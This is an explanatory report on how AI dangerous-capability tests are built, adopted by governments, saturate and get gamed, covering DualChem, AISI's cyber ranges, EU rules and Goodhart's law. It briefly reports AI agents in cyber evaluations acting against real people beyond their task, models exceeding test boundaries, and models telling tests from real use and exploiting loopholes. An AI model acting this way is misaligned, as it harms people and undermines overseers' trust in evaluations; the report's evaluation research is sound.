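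The reply is convincing where a commitment is specific. An outsider can check whether a company was three days late, but whether a model gives "meaningful" help is a judgement, and the company can change that judgement without changing its written policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that where companies kept no log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. The company requires a full external review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information, though the Trust can ask for one at other times.

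California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A fixed score on a named test would be much easier to enforce, but it would tie the law to a test that might stop being informative within a year. It would also give companies another reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

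## Getting a test into government evaluation

A government institute doesn't sell the models it tests, so it has less reason than a company to interpret a worrying score generously. It can use a public benchmark, commission a test from an outside team, or build its own. Test makers have to do different things for each route, and some routes leave much less evidence than others.

| Route | What it asks of an outside team | What the team can expect to learn |
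|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Items that anyone can obtain, clear instructions, and software that runs on the institute's systems | Nothing, unless the institute names the test in a report |
| Commissioned test | A relationship with officials, a subject of their choosing, and perhaps its own funding | That officials have the test, but not necessarily what they do with it |
| Government-built test | Specialist skills, as a contractor or reviewer | Whatever the institute shares with its contractors |

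Releasing a benchmark publicly takes the least work for a team, because an institute can run it without asking. The British and American institutes did this with Cybench in 2024. A team can make this more likely by writing the test for Inspect, the toolkit that several governments already use.

Governments may be starting to rely less on public benchmarks. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. Scale builds private tests, so it benefits if officials agree, but Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST also keeps the data for its platform exclusive. Public benchmarks still suit an institute that wants to compare its results with others' or has no time to build its own tests.

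### DualChem, a commissioned test

DualChem began with a research agreement that Scale signed in February 2025 with the American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop, the idea came from Scale's contacts with the centre in its early days. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

Government specialists also helped set the scope and question categories, as Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem*. Chemists then wrote 600 questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale ran the test on about 30 models and announced it on 28 October 2026, 20 months after the agreement. It published the scores in a paper but withheld the questions.

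The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same request could serve honest research or a weapon. Models answered about half of them correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Their ratings of each case's seriousness agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Answering isn't necessarily a failure, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have a good reason. Sehwag acknowledges that safeguards have to be balanced against useful work.

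Scale also measured uplift and found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks on their own and about 48% with a model's help. They would count as novices under OpenAI's framework, though they are not beginners in the ordinary sense, so the result is relevant to its threshold. But it concerns answers to questions, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models showed that such answers may reveal little about practical work.

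The public record shows that Scale built DualChem with government help and ran it, but not that any agency has adopted it. Neither Scale's announcement nor FedScoop's report names an agency that has run the test, a model that an agency has judged with it, or a score that would trigger action. Fenkell called DualChem "another tool" for assessing risk and hoped it would be the first step towards a testing capacity for the whole government. The announcement is only five weeks old, so the lack of evidence isn't surprising, and officials may have used the test privately before then.

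A team that wants to follow Scale should check who will pay. DualChem came from a type of agreement under which federal law lets American agencies contribute staff, facilities and equipment but not give money to the partner. Scale is a large company that hopes for more government work and can treat a free benchmark as an investment. A university group would probably need a separate grant, and would have to keep its staff together for a year or two while officials settled the scope.

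### The British cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has mostly built its own tests of hacking ability. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which also gives the results of a second round of tests. The table combines these results with those AISI published on 1 December for Zero Energy, the hardest range.

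| Range | Target | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network with weak defences | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with strong defences | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
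| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to show a modest improvement. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives P ≈ 0.37). The Zero Energy result is much firmer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%.

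AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin reported. In this route, outside specialists helped build and review the test without publishing a benchmark of their own. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the work on Zero Energy included threat modelling, in which designers consider who might attack a system and how.

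The earlier ranges contained a planted weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy did not. This makes the test more realistic but its failures harder to interpret. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, it could have been because the network had no usable way in. The failures became good evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol only when another model succeeded. Builders who don't plant a route should expect this problem, and could ask skilled human attackers to try the network first.

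GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure that made the headlines. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

Some of the conditions helped the models. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

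Such tests are also hard to run safely. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task called for. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, and tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A small outside team could write tasks for a range, but few could contain a model able to attack real systems. The pause also shows that even an institute with NCSC support may be unable to run its most important tests for weeks.

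### What the result adds to OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

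Zero Energy bears mainly on the second. The models attacked a well-defended network from start to finish, without help, and found routes that nobody had planted. This result is closer to the wording of a threshold than benchmark scores usually are, so it goes beyond the usual finding that danger can't be ruled out. But Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so it can't show whether the models could break into many real critical systems.

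Zero Energy would have tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, more severely if defenders had been watching the network. Evasion was GPT-6 Astra's weaker skill in an earlier result from the security company Irregular, which compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 94% for the older model to 100% on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion.

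Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but both may be right, since Irregular's targets may have been harder, or AISI may have given the model more time or a better starting point. If a decision-maker had only one of these reports, their view of how close the model was to the threshold would have depended on which one, so it helps to have two evaluators even when both are competent.

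AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models are at the "Critical" level, but OpenAI probably did not base that view on them. OpenAI had said before GPT-6 Astra's release that it could not rule out the level, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published its results. AISI had finished its tests by 13 November, so OpenAI may have seen the results privately, but there is no public evidence that they affected the rating.

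The result had a clearer effect elsewhere in government. The NCSC, which had reviewed the design, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

### The American centre in 2026

The American centre's public role shrank, and its name changed twice in under two years, so anyone tracing its work has to search under three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

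In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays this from a newspaper that cited several unnamed people. An outside team had been most likely to learn from these reports that the government had used the team's test.

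Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, set up a separate process for cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmarking process.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These become "covered frontier models".
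3. The government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before anyone else receives it.
4. The developer can then release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't publicly define a covered model. A benchmark score could have a direct consequence under the order, which seldom happens under a company's framework, but outsiders can't see the benchmark or the score.

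The Federation objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. It wants government-contracted research centres to assess the standards, while officials keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. But they are less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors one of the centres that the Federation names, at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Adding technical reviewers is worthwhile, but the proposal wouldn't let the public or most test builders see what the process measures.

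On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document, the measures or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out except the names of two officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Marcus describes the framework as a way of deciding which models companies may release, which goes further than the public facts support, because the White House calls it voluntary.

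The centre's latest change of name came in the autumn. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported that President Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By late October the centre had become CAISSI. The new name is a poor guide to the centre's work. DualChem started under the first name and came out under the latest one, so at least one technical project survived both changes.

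NIST has continued to publish guidance on methods, such as its November draft on uplift, so a team could still plan to contribute to a method or build a test with CAISI's staff. The team would find it much harder to predict who will use that test in a year, or whether a security agency will prefer a classified one.

### European duties without a named benchmark

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but doesn't specify which tests they must use. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

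A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, adds some detail. Its chapter on safety and security covers four risks: cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations, using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of uplift. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

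This wording creates demand for good tests but doesn't guarantee demand for any particular one. A test developer can tell a company that its old benchmark no longer reflects the state of the art, but the company can replace it with a rival's test or one of its own. A benchmark could gain more legal weight through the rules on which models count as having systemic risk, because the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators to those rules without a new Act.

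Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents from a company and, if they are not enough to judge whether the company complies, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. For either purpose it can request access to the model, including the source code. It can require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

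These powers change the impact chain more than any British or American rule. Outside evaluators normally need a developer's consent, but the Commission can penalise developers that refuse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observed that most risk management was still voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices law. The Commission could also be a customer for test builders, since its AI Office already has a contract with METR.

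The European route may not leave a much better public record. Under the code, companies send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk. An outsider might therefore learn that a company evaluated a model for cyber risk, but not which benchmark it used.

### What secrecy protects, and what it hides

Governments, like other test builders, have reason to keep test items secret, because publishing them could contaminate training data or help attackers. A published cut-off would also let a company aim just below it. Even the name of a test could occasionally reveal which weakness an agency is worried about.

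Those reasons are much weaker when an agency discloses merely that it ran a particular test on a particular model, especially after the model's release. AISI named the Zero Energy range, the models, the number of runs and their cost, and disclosed its own setup error, so readers could judge how far to trust the result. If AISI had reported only that the models were dangerous, nobody outside the agency would have known about the extra access or the absence of defenders.

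Outside scrutiny has also become more valuable because testing has become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Even excellent staff can miss such problems, and when the process is classified, fewer people can notice them.

Secrecy also makes a test's influence harder to trace, because a lack of evidence stops being informative. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 40% estimate that an agency ran a certain test, and then finds no public mention of it. If agencies mention 60% of the tests they run, the estimate should fall to

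(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6) ≈ 0.21

If they mention only 5%, it should hardly move:

(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The numbers are invented, but they show why someone tracing American use of a test should interpret a lack of public mentions after June 2026 differently from a lack of them in 2024. A funder who counts only public mentions would conclude that government adoption had collapsed, when it might have grown without being publicly reported.

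A team that builds a commissioned test can reduce this problem by asking, before it signs an agreement, for permission to say later that an agency ran the test, roughly when, and on what kind of model. The questions and scores would stay private. Scale published its own results for about 30 models, so such agreements can allow some disclosure.

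## When a benchmark stops separating models, and how to replace it

When the best models all score about the same on a test, the test is saturated, and its results can't show whether the newest model is more dangerous than the last. A company or government institute can keep running it long after this happens. Saturation is the most predictable way for a good test to lose its influence. Test developers can plan for it, but they need a way to tell when it has happened.

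### How to tell when a benchmark is saturated

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score that models seem able to reach. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition leaves out human performance because two models can both beat experts and still differ from each other.

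The highest reachable score may be well below 100%, since many tests contain faulty items. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks describe the software flaw too vaguely. ExploitGym's builders told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. Grading errors also lower scores. Anthropic found correct answers marked wrong in its own Cybench results.

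Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into an index between 0 and 1:

1. Take the square root of the number of test items, n, to get an "effective" size. A 500-item test counts as about 22 items. This stops a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the comparison.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the k-th best model's score, sₖ. This is roughly how much the gap could vary by chance: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + sₖ(1 − sₖ)) / √n].
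3. Divide the gap by its standard error: R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE.
4. Calculate the index as exp(−R²).

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is twice its standard error, the index is about 0.02. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

Cybench makes a good example. Anthropic ran 35 of its 40 tasks on four models for the Claude Mythos Preview system card. *Cybench*, a web page that transcribes the card's chart, gives scores of 1.00 for Mythos Preview, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. The effective size is √35, or about 5.92. Comparing the best model with the third best (k = 3) gives:

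SE = √[(0 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 5.92] ≈ 0.081

R = 0.04 / 0.081 ≈ 0.50

index = exp(−0.50²) ≈ 0.78

With k = 4, the gap is 0.11, its standard error is about 0.129, R is about 0.86, and the index falls to 0.48. The same chart therefore shows either high or only moderate saturation, depending on whether the calculation includes Opus 4.5. The study uses k = 5 by default, which would need a fifth model.

The index is moderate even though two models solved everything, because it depends on the gap between the best model and the k-th, not on how far the best score is from the maximum. Opus 4.5 was the oldest of the four models, so including it makes the index mostly a measure of past progress. No future model can score above 1.00, whatever the index. A benchmark builder should also check the best score and include leading models from several developers.

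The result also depends heavily on the square root. If the calculation used the full count of 35 tasks instead of its square root, the index for k = 4 would be about 0.01, and Cybench would look barely saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept their place on the five-level saturation scale. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is finished.

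### What wears a benchmark out

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Benchmarks change levels easily, so this share is best reported as about half.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is small, and the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own, though age remained one of the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered several factors together.

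Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. For any given gap between two models, more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index. Using larger benchmarks is still sound advice, because they can detect smaller differences.

Several popular precautions made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample had only four of them, far too few to show that keeping tests private doesn't help. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did no better than multiple-choice ones. LiveBench stopped separating the top models even though its builders regularly replace questions to keep them out of training data. Its top five models scored within 1.1 points of one another, for an index of 0.99, though the best scored only about 79%. By the study's definition, LiveBench looks stagnated and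 could become useful again if a new kind of model pulls ahead. Expert-written benchmarks, however, seemed to last longer than others of a similar age.

The study found almost no correlation between the number of developer reports that included a benchmark and its saturation (ρ = 0.05, p = 0.73), even though developers have a reason to improve the scores they report. It also found no clear link between citations and saturation after accounting for the benchmark's age.

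If that result holds for safety tests, builders needn't worry that popularity will shorten a test's life. They could expect models to improve and prepare a replacement. But the evidence is thin. With only 60 benchmarks, a true correlation of 0.2 or even 0.3 would be hard to rule out. Benchmarks drawn from developers' reports also had to appear in at least five reports to qualify, so the study can't show what happens when an obscure test becomes popular. And only one of the 60, AIR-Bench, is plainly a safety benchmark.

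Older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that this is because developers gradually optimise for a fixed target, but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. The same pattern would appear if models had become better at everything.

### How quickly cyber tests run out

AISI tracks hacking ability with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time.

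| When AISI made the estimate | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| After testing Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Both models well above the earlier trends; no new estimate | Unknown |

These estimates would have misled anyone who used them to predict how long a test would stay useful. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, about 5.5 doublings from 16 minutes. Starting from Sonnet 4.5, models would have taken 44 months to reach that length at the first rate, or 26 months at the second. But about half a year after the first estimate, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt.

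To keep using the measure, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task, although it allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes old and new results comparable, but the results understate what current models can do, so a government would need a different test to assess the danger today.

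The exact doubling times are uncertain because experts have completed only a little over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and other experts estimated how long the rest would take. But leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the rapid growth doesn't depend on one unusual result. AISI also has a set of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

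Saturated tests have already confused a public argument about risk. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the scores looked similar because some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and because many of the benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the difference.

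Epoch AI then combined about fifteen benchmarks, including the newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so it is more certain that Mythos Preview was ahead than by how much. Someone who had seen only the older tests could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating.

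Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used real-world reports to assess whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding them. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had also begun spending much more on the search, which a good benchmark could have controlled for by holding the budget constant, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

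The newer tests also saturated quickly. Epoch AI described ExploitBench as unsaturated on 11 June 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it by 1 September.

### Maintaining a test from launch to retirement

Maintaining a benchmark starts before publication, by leaving models enough room to improve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a benchmark already dead if they start at 80%. It also relays a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better.

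A test like that would last longer, but its first users would learn very little from it. A builder can avoid this problem by including several levels of difficulty, as Irregular did with FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

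The Elite level leaves room for later models to improve, while the other levels already show progress. But Irregular's results show that difficulty is hard to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Benchmark builders should check their difficulty labels against results before relying on an unsolved top level to stay hard.

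Once people start using the test, every score needs a margin of error. Repeating a small set of tasks measures only part of that error. Anthropic ran each of the 35 Cybench tasks 10 times on Mythos Preview and 30 times on the other models, which gives a precise score for those tasks but doesn't show how the models would do on others of the same kind. The builder needs more tasks to estimate that.

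Small changes near a benchmark's ceiling can matter for safety. On OpenAI's automated tests of prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to try to hijack a model, the defence success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. A small test would miss this change, because a model that passes 35 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 8%, at the 95% confidence level.

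Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to write down their criteria for revising or retiring a test while they are designing it. For example, a team might decide to stop using its test to compare leading models once the best models from three developers score within the margin of error of each other and close to the maximum. If the rule is public, users know when to stop relying on a score, and it is harder for the builders to keep promoting a test because it made them well known.

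When to replace a benchmark depends on its purpose. A test used to rule out danger may stop being useful long before it is saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test still separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, but neither model scored low enough to be reassuring. A saturated test of refusals may still be worth keeping because it is easy to run and can reveal a regression. If every recent model has scored 99%, a score of 80% from the next one is an important warning to the developer.

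OpenAI's system card is an example of what developers should tell users when they retire a test. In it, OpenAI names two prompt-injection tests that it dropped because recent models had saturated them. It also says it introduced harder conversation tests after the older ones became relatively saturated, and warns readers not to compare scores directly with those in earlier cards, because datasets and graders change. The warning is honest, but outsiders still can't follow the trend across those changes.

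A builder can preserve the trend by running several models on both the old test and its successor before retiring the old one. Epoch AI's combined index relies on this kind of overlap. The old test must still separate some of the models when this is done, which is another reason to start the successor early. If a team took as long as AISI did to build Zero Energy, and started only after its first test reached the ceiling, it would have no useful test for five months and no good way to connect the two sets of scores.

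### Choosing a replacement

A benchmark's successor can be a harder version of the same benchmark or a different kind of test. The table gives a sense of scale. Its first two rows assume that each item takes 5 to 24 hours to prepare, as each vulnerability in CVE-Bench did.

| Replacement | Rough cost | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|
| Harder fixed set | 200–960 hours for 40 items | Excellent until it saturates |
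| Refreshed items | 100–480 hours for each batch of 20 | Fair, if older models also take each new batch |
| Realistic range | Five months to build Zero Energy, plus secure facilities | Good on one range, poor between ranges |
| Human trial | More than 22,000 hours of participants' time in the 2025 biology trial | Each trial has its own control group, but participants and tasks change |

Replacing a benchmark with a harder fixed set is the cheapest option and the easiest for companies to adopt, because they can keep the same software. But a harder set separates models only temporarily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments.

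Replacing old test items with new ones suits subjects that constantly produce new material, such as software flaws. After GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, which still separated them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on it.

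The drop from 100% to 39% doesn't measure how much the model had memorised. The original ExploitBench contains flaws that experts know or strongly suspect an attacker can use to run code, and the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. OpenAI reported how often the model ran code on the newer flaws, while ExploitBench also gives credit for intermediate steps. With only twenty tasks, a score of 39% has a standard error of about 11 points if each task counts once. A larger batch would cost more but would let the builder tell a hard batch from a weak model.

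Realistic ranges are better for judging whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that companies generally moved towards them in 2026, replacing staged puzzles with tasks such as reaching a restricted network. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, told Axios that even the newer tests covered only the basics. He wants tests to measure the effort and cost of longer attacks, as well as whether the attacks succeed.

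Running models on a range costs little compared with building and containing it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of their cyber tests. A small team may be able to rent a range instead of building one. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios on hosted networks, along with custom ones. The client would still have to check that the host can contain the model.

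A human trial comes closest to showing whether a model helps someone cause harm, but it is too slow to repeat for every release. Each trial compares people using AI with a control group working without it at the same date, which helps when comparing results over time. That advantage will shrink as AI becomes part of ordinary search engines and software. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and it gets harder every year to recruit people who work as they did then.

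For most teams, a sensible default is to refresh the benchmark while keeping a core of unchanged items. The core lets them keep tracking the trend, and the new items restore some difficulty. Every year or so, teams can then use ranges and human trials to check whether scores from the cheaper benchmark still correspond to anything outside the test.

### Fund a test, or a team?

Most of this work happens after the first paper, when a grant for a single test has usually run out. Suppose a test takes nine months to build and stays informative for twelve. If a funder waits until it is saturated and then takes six months to find and approve a new team, users will have an informative test for 12 months in every 27, or 44% of the time. A standing team that started building each successor nine months before the current test saturated could keep an informative test available throughout.

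Real tests may expire too fast even for that. If a team took five months to build each test and each test lasted three months, users would have no working test 40% of the time. The team would have to build two at once or refresh items continually. A standing team is useful partly because it can change plans in this way when a forecast turns out wrong, as AISI's did.

A standing team also keeps things that are hard to replace, such as working software, trusted contacts at companies, and a sense of which tasks are difficult for models. Without one, a test may go unmaintained, as happened to most of the tests discussed in Li and colleagues' interviews.

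The argument for funding tests one at a time is that most probably won't be adopted. A permanent team could spend years perfecting a series of tests nobody needs, and its early choices might crowd out better ideas from elsewhere. Separate grants let a funder try several approaches and stop paying for those that fail. They also suit tests that stay useful for a long time and trials meant to answer a single question.

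A funder can get most of both benefits by paying for a first version and reserving money for a second. The team would receive the reserved money once a company or institute confirmed, privately if necessary, that it had run the test and wanted to keep using it. In cybersecurity, the funder should make that decision soon after launch. If it waits two or three years for evidence that the test is useful, the test will probably be saturated before the money arrives.

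## When the test becomes a target

A test can lose its value even while models still get different scores on it. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known form in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) illustrates the law with a campaign against rats in French-colonial Hanoi. Officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

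### Four variants, and how they differ from saturation

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The mildest is the regressional variant, in which choosing the top scorer partly selects for luck because a measure never matches the goal perfectly. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that refuses the most harmful requests. If half the variation in scores is noise, a winner that scored 10 points above average will probably score only about 5 points above average on a fresh test.

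In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes scores outside the range where they tracked the goal. Virologists who answer more test questions correctly are probably better in the laboratory. Developers have pushed models' scores above those of experts, where nobody had checked whether this relationship held. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial gained little clear benefit from such models.

The causal variant arises when the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Good programmers solve more benchmark problems, but memorising the answers does not make a model better at programming. In the adversarial variant, somebody with a different aim games the measure. In AI testing, this can be the company or the model itself.

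In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by a very large amount. Memorising answers is usually a weak case, because it raises the score without changing the ability. Hanoi's bounty on rats was a strong case, because it encouraged people to breed them.

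A rising score alone does not establish any of this, because a test also saturates when models improve. The way to tell the difference is to change the questions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview's training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Staff rewrote 100 items so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, so memorisation probably explains little of their performance. Anthropic left out the model's score on another test, MMMU-Pro, because many of the images were in the training data and staff could not easily write equivalent questions.

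### Who gains from which score

Developers benefit from high scores on tests of behaviour such as refusal or honesty. Training for such a test is not necessarily bad, because it can teach the model what the test's builder wanted, such as refusing requests for weapons. It becomes a problem when the model improves only on requests that resemble the test, but the developer advertises it as safer.

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can spare a developer from adding safeguards. The easiest way to get a low score is to put less effort into elicitation, for instance by giving the model fewer tools or attempts. Outsiders would struggle to notice this. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks.

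Scores can also be unintentionally low. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent tests. Most evaluators reached the model through its programming interface, where a flagged prompt produced a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead, and evaluators had to search separate logs to find which answers were Fable 5's. They then had to decide whether to measure the model or the product, which can have quite different scores.

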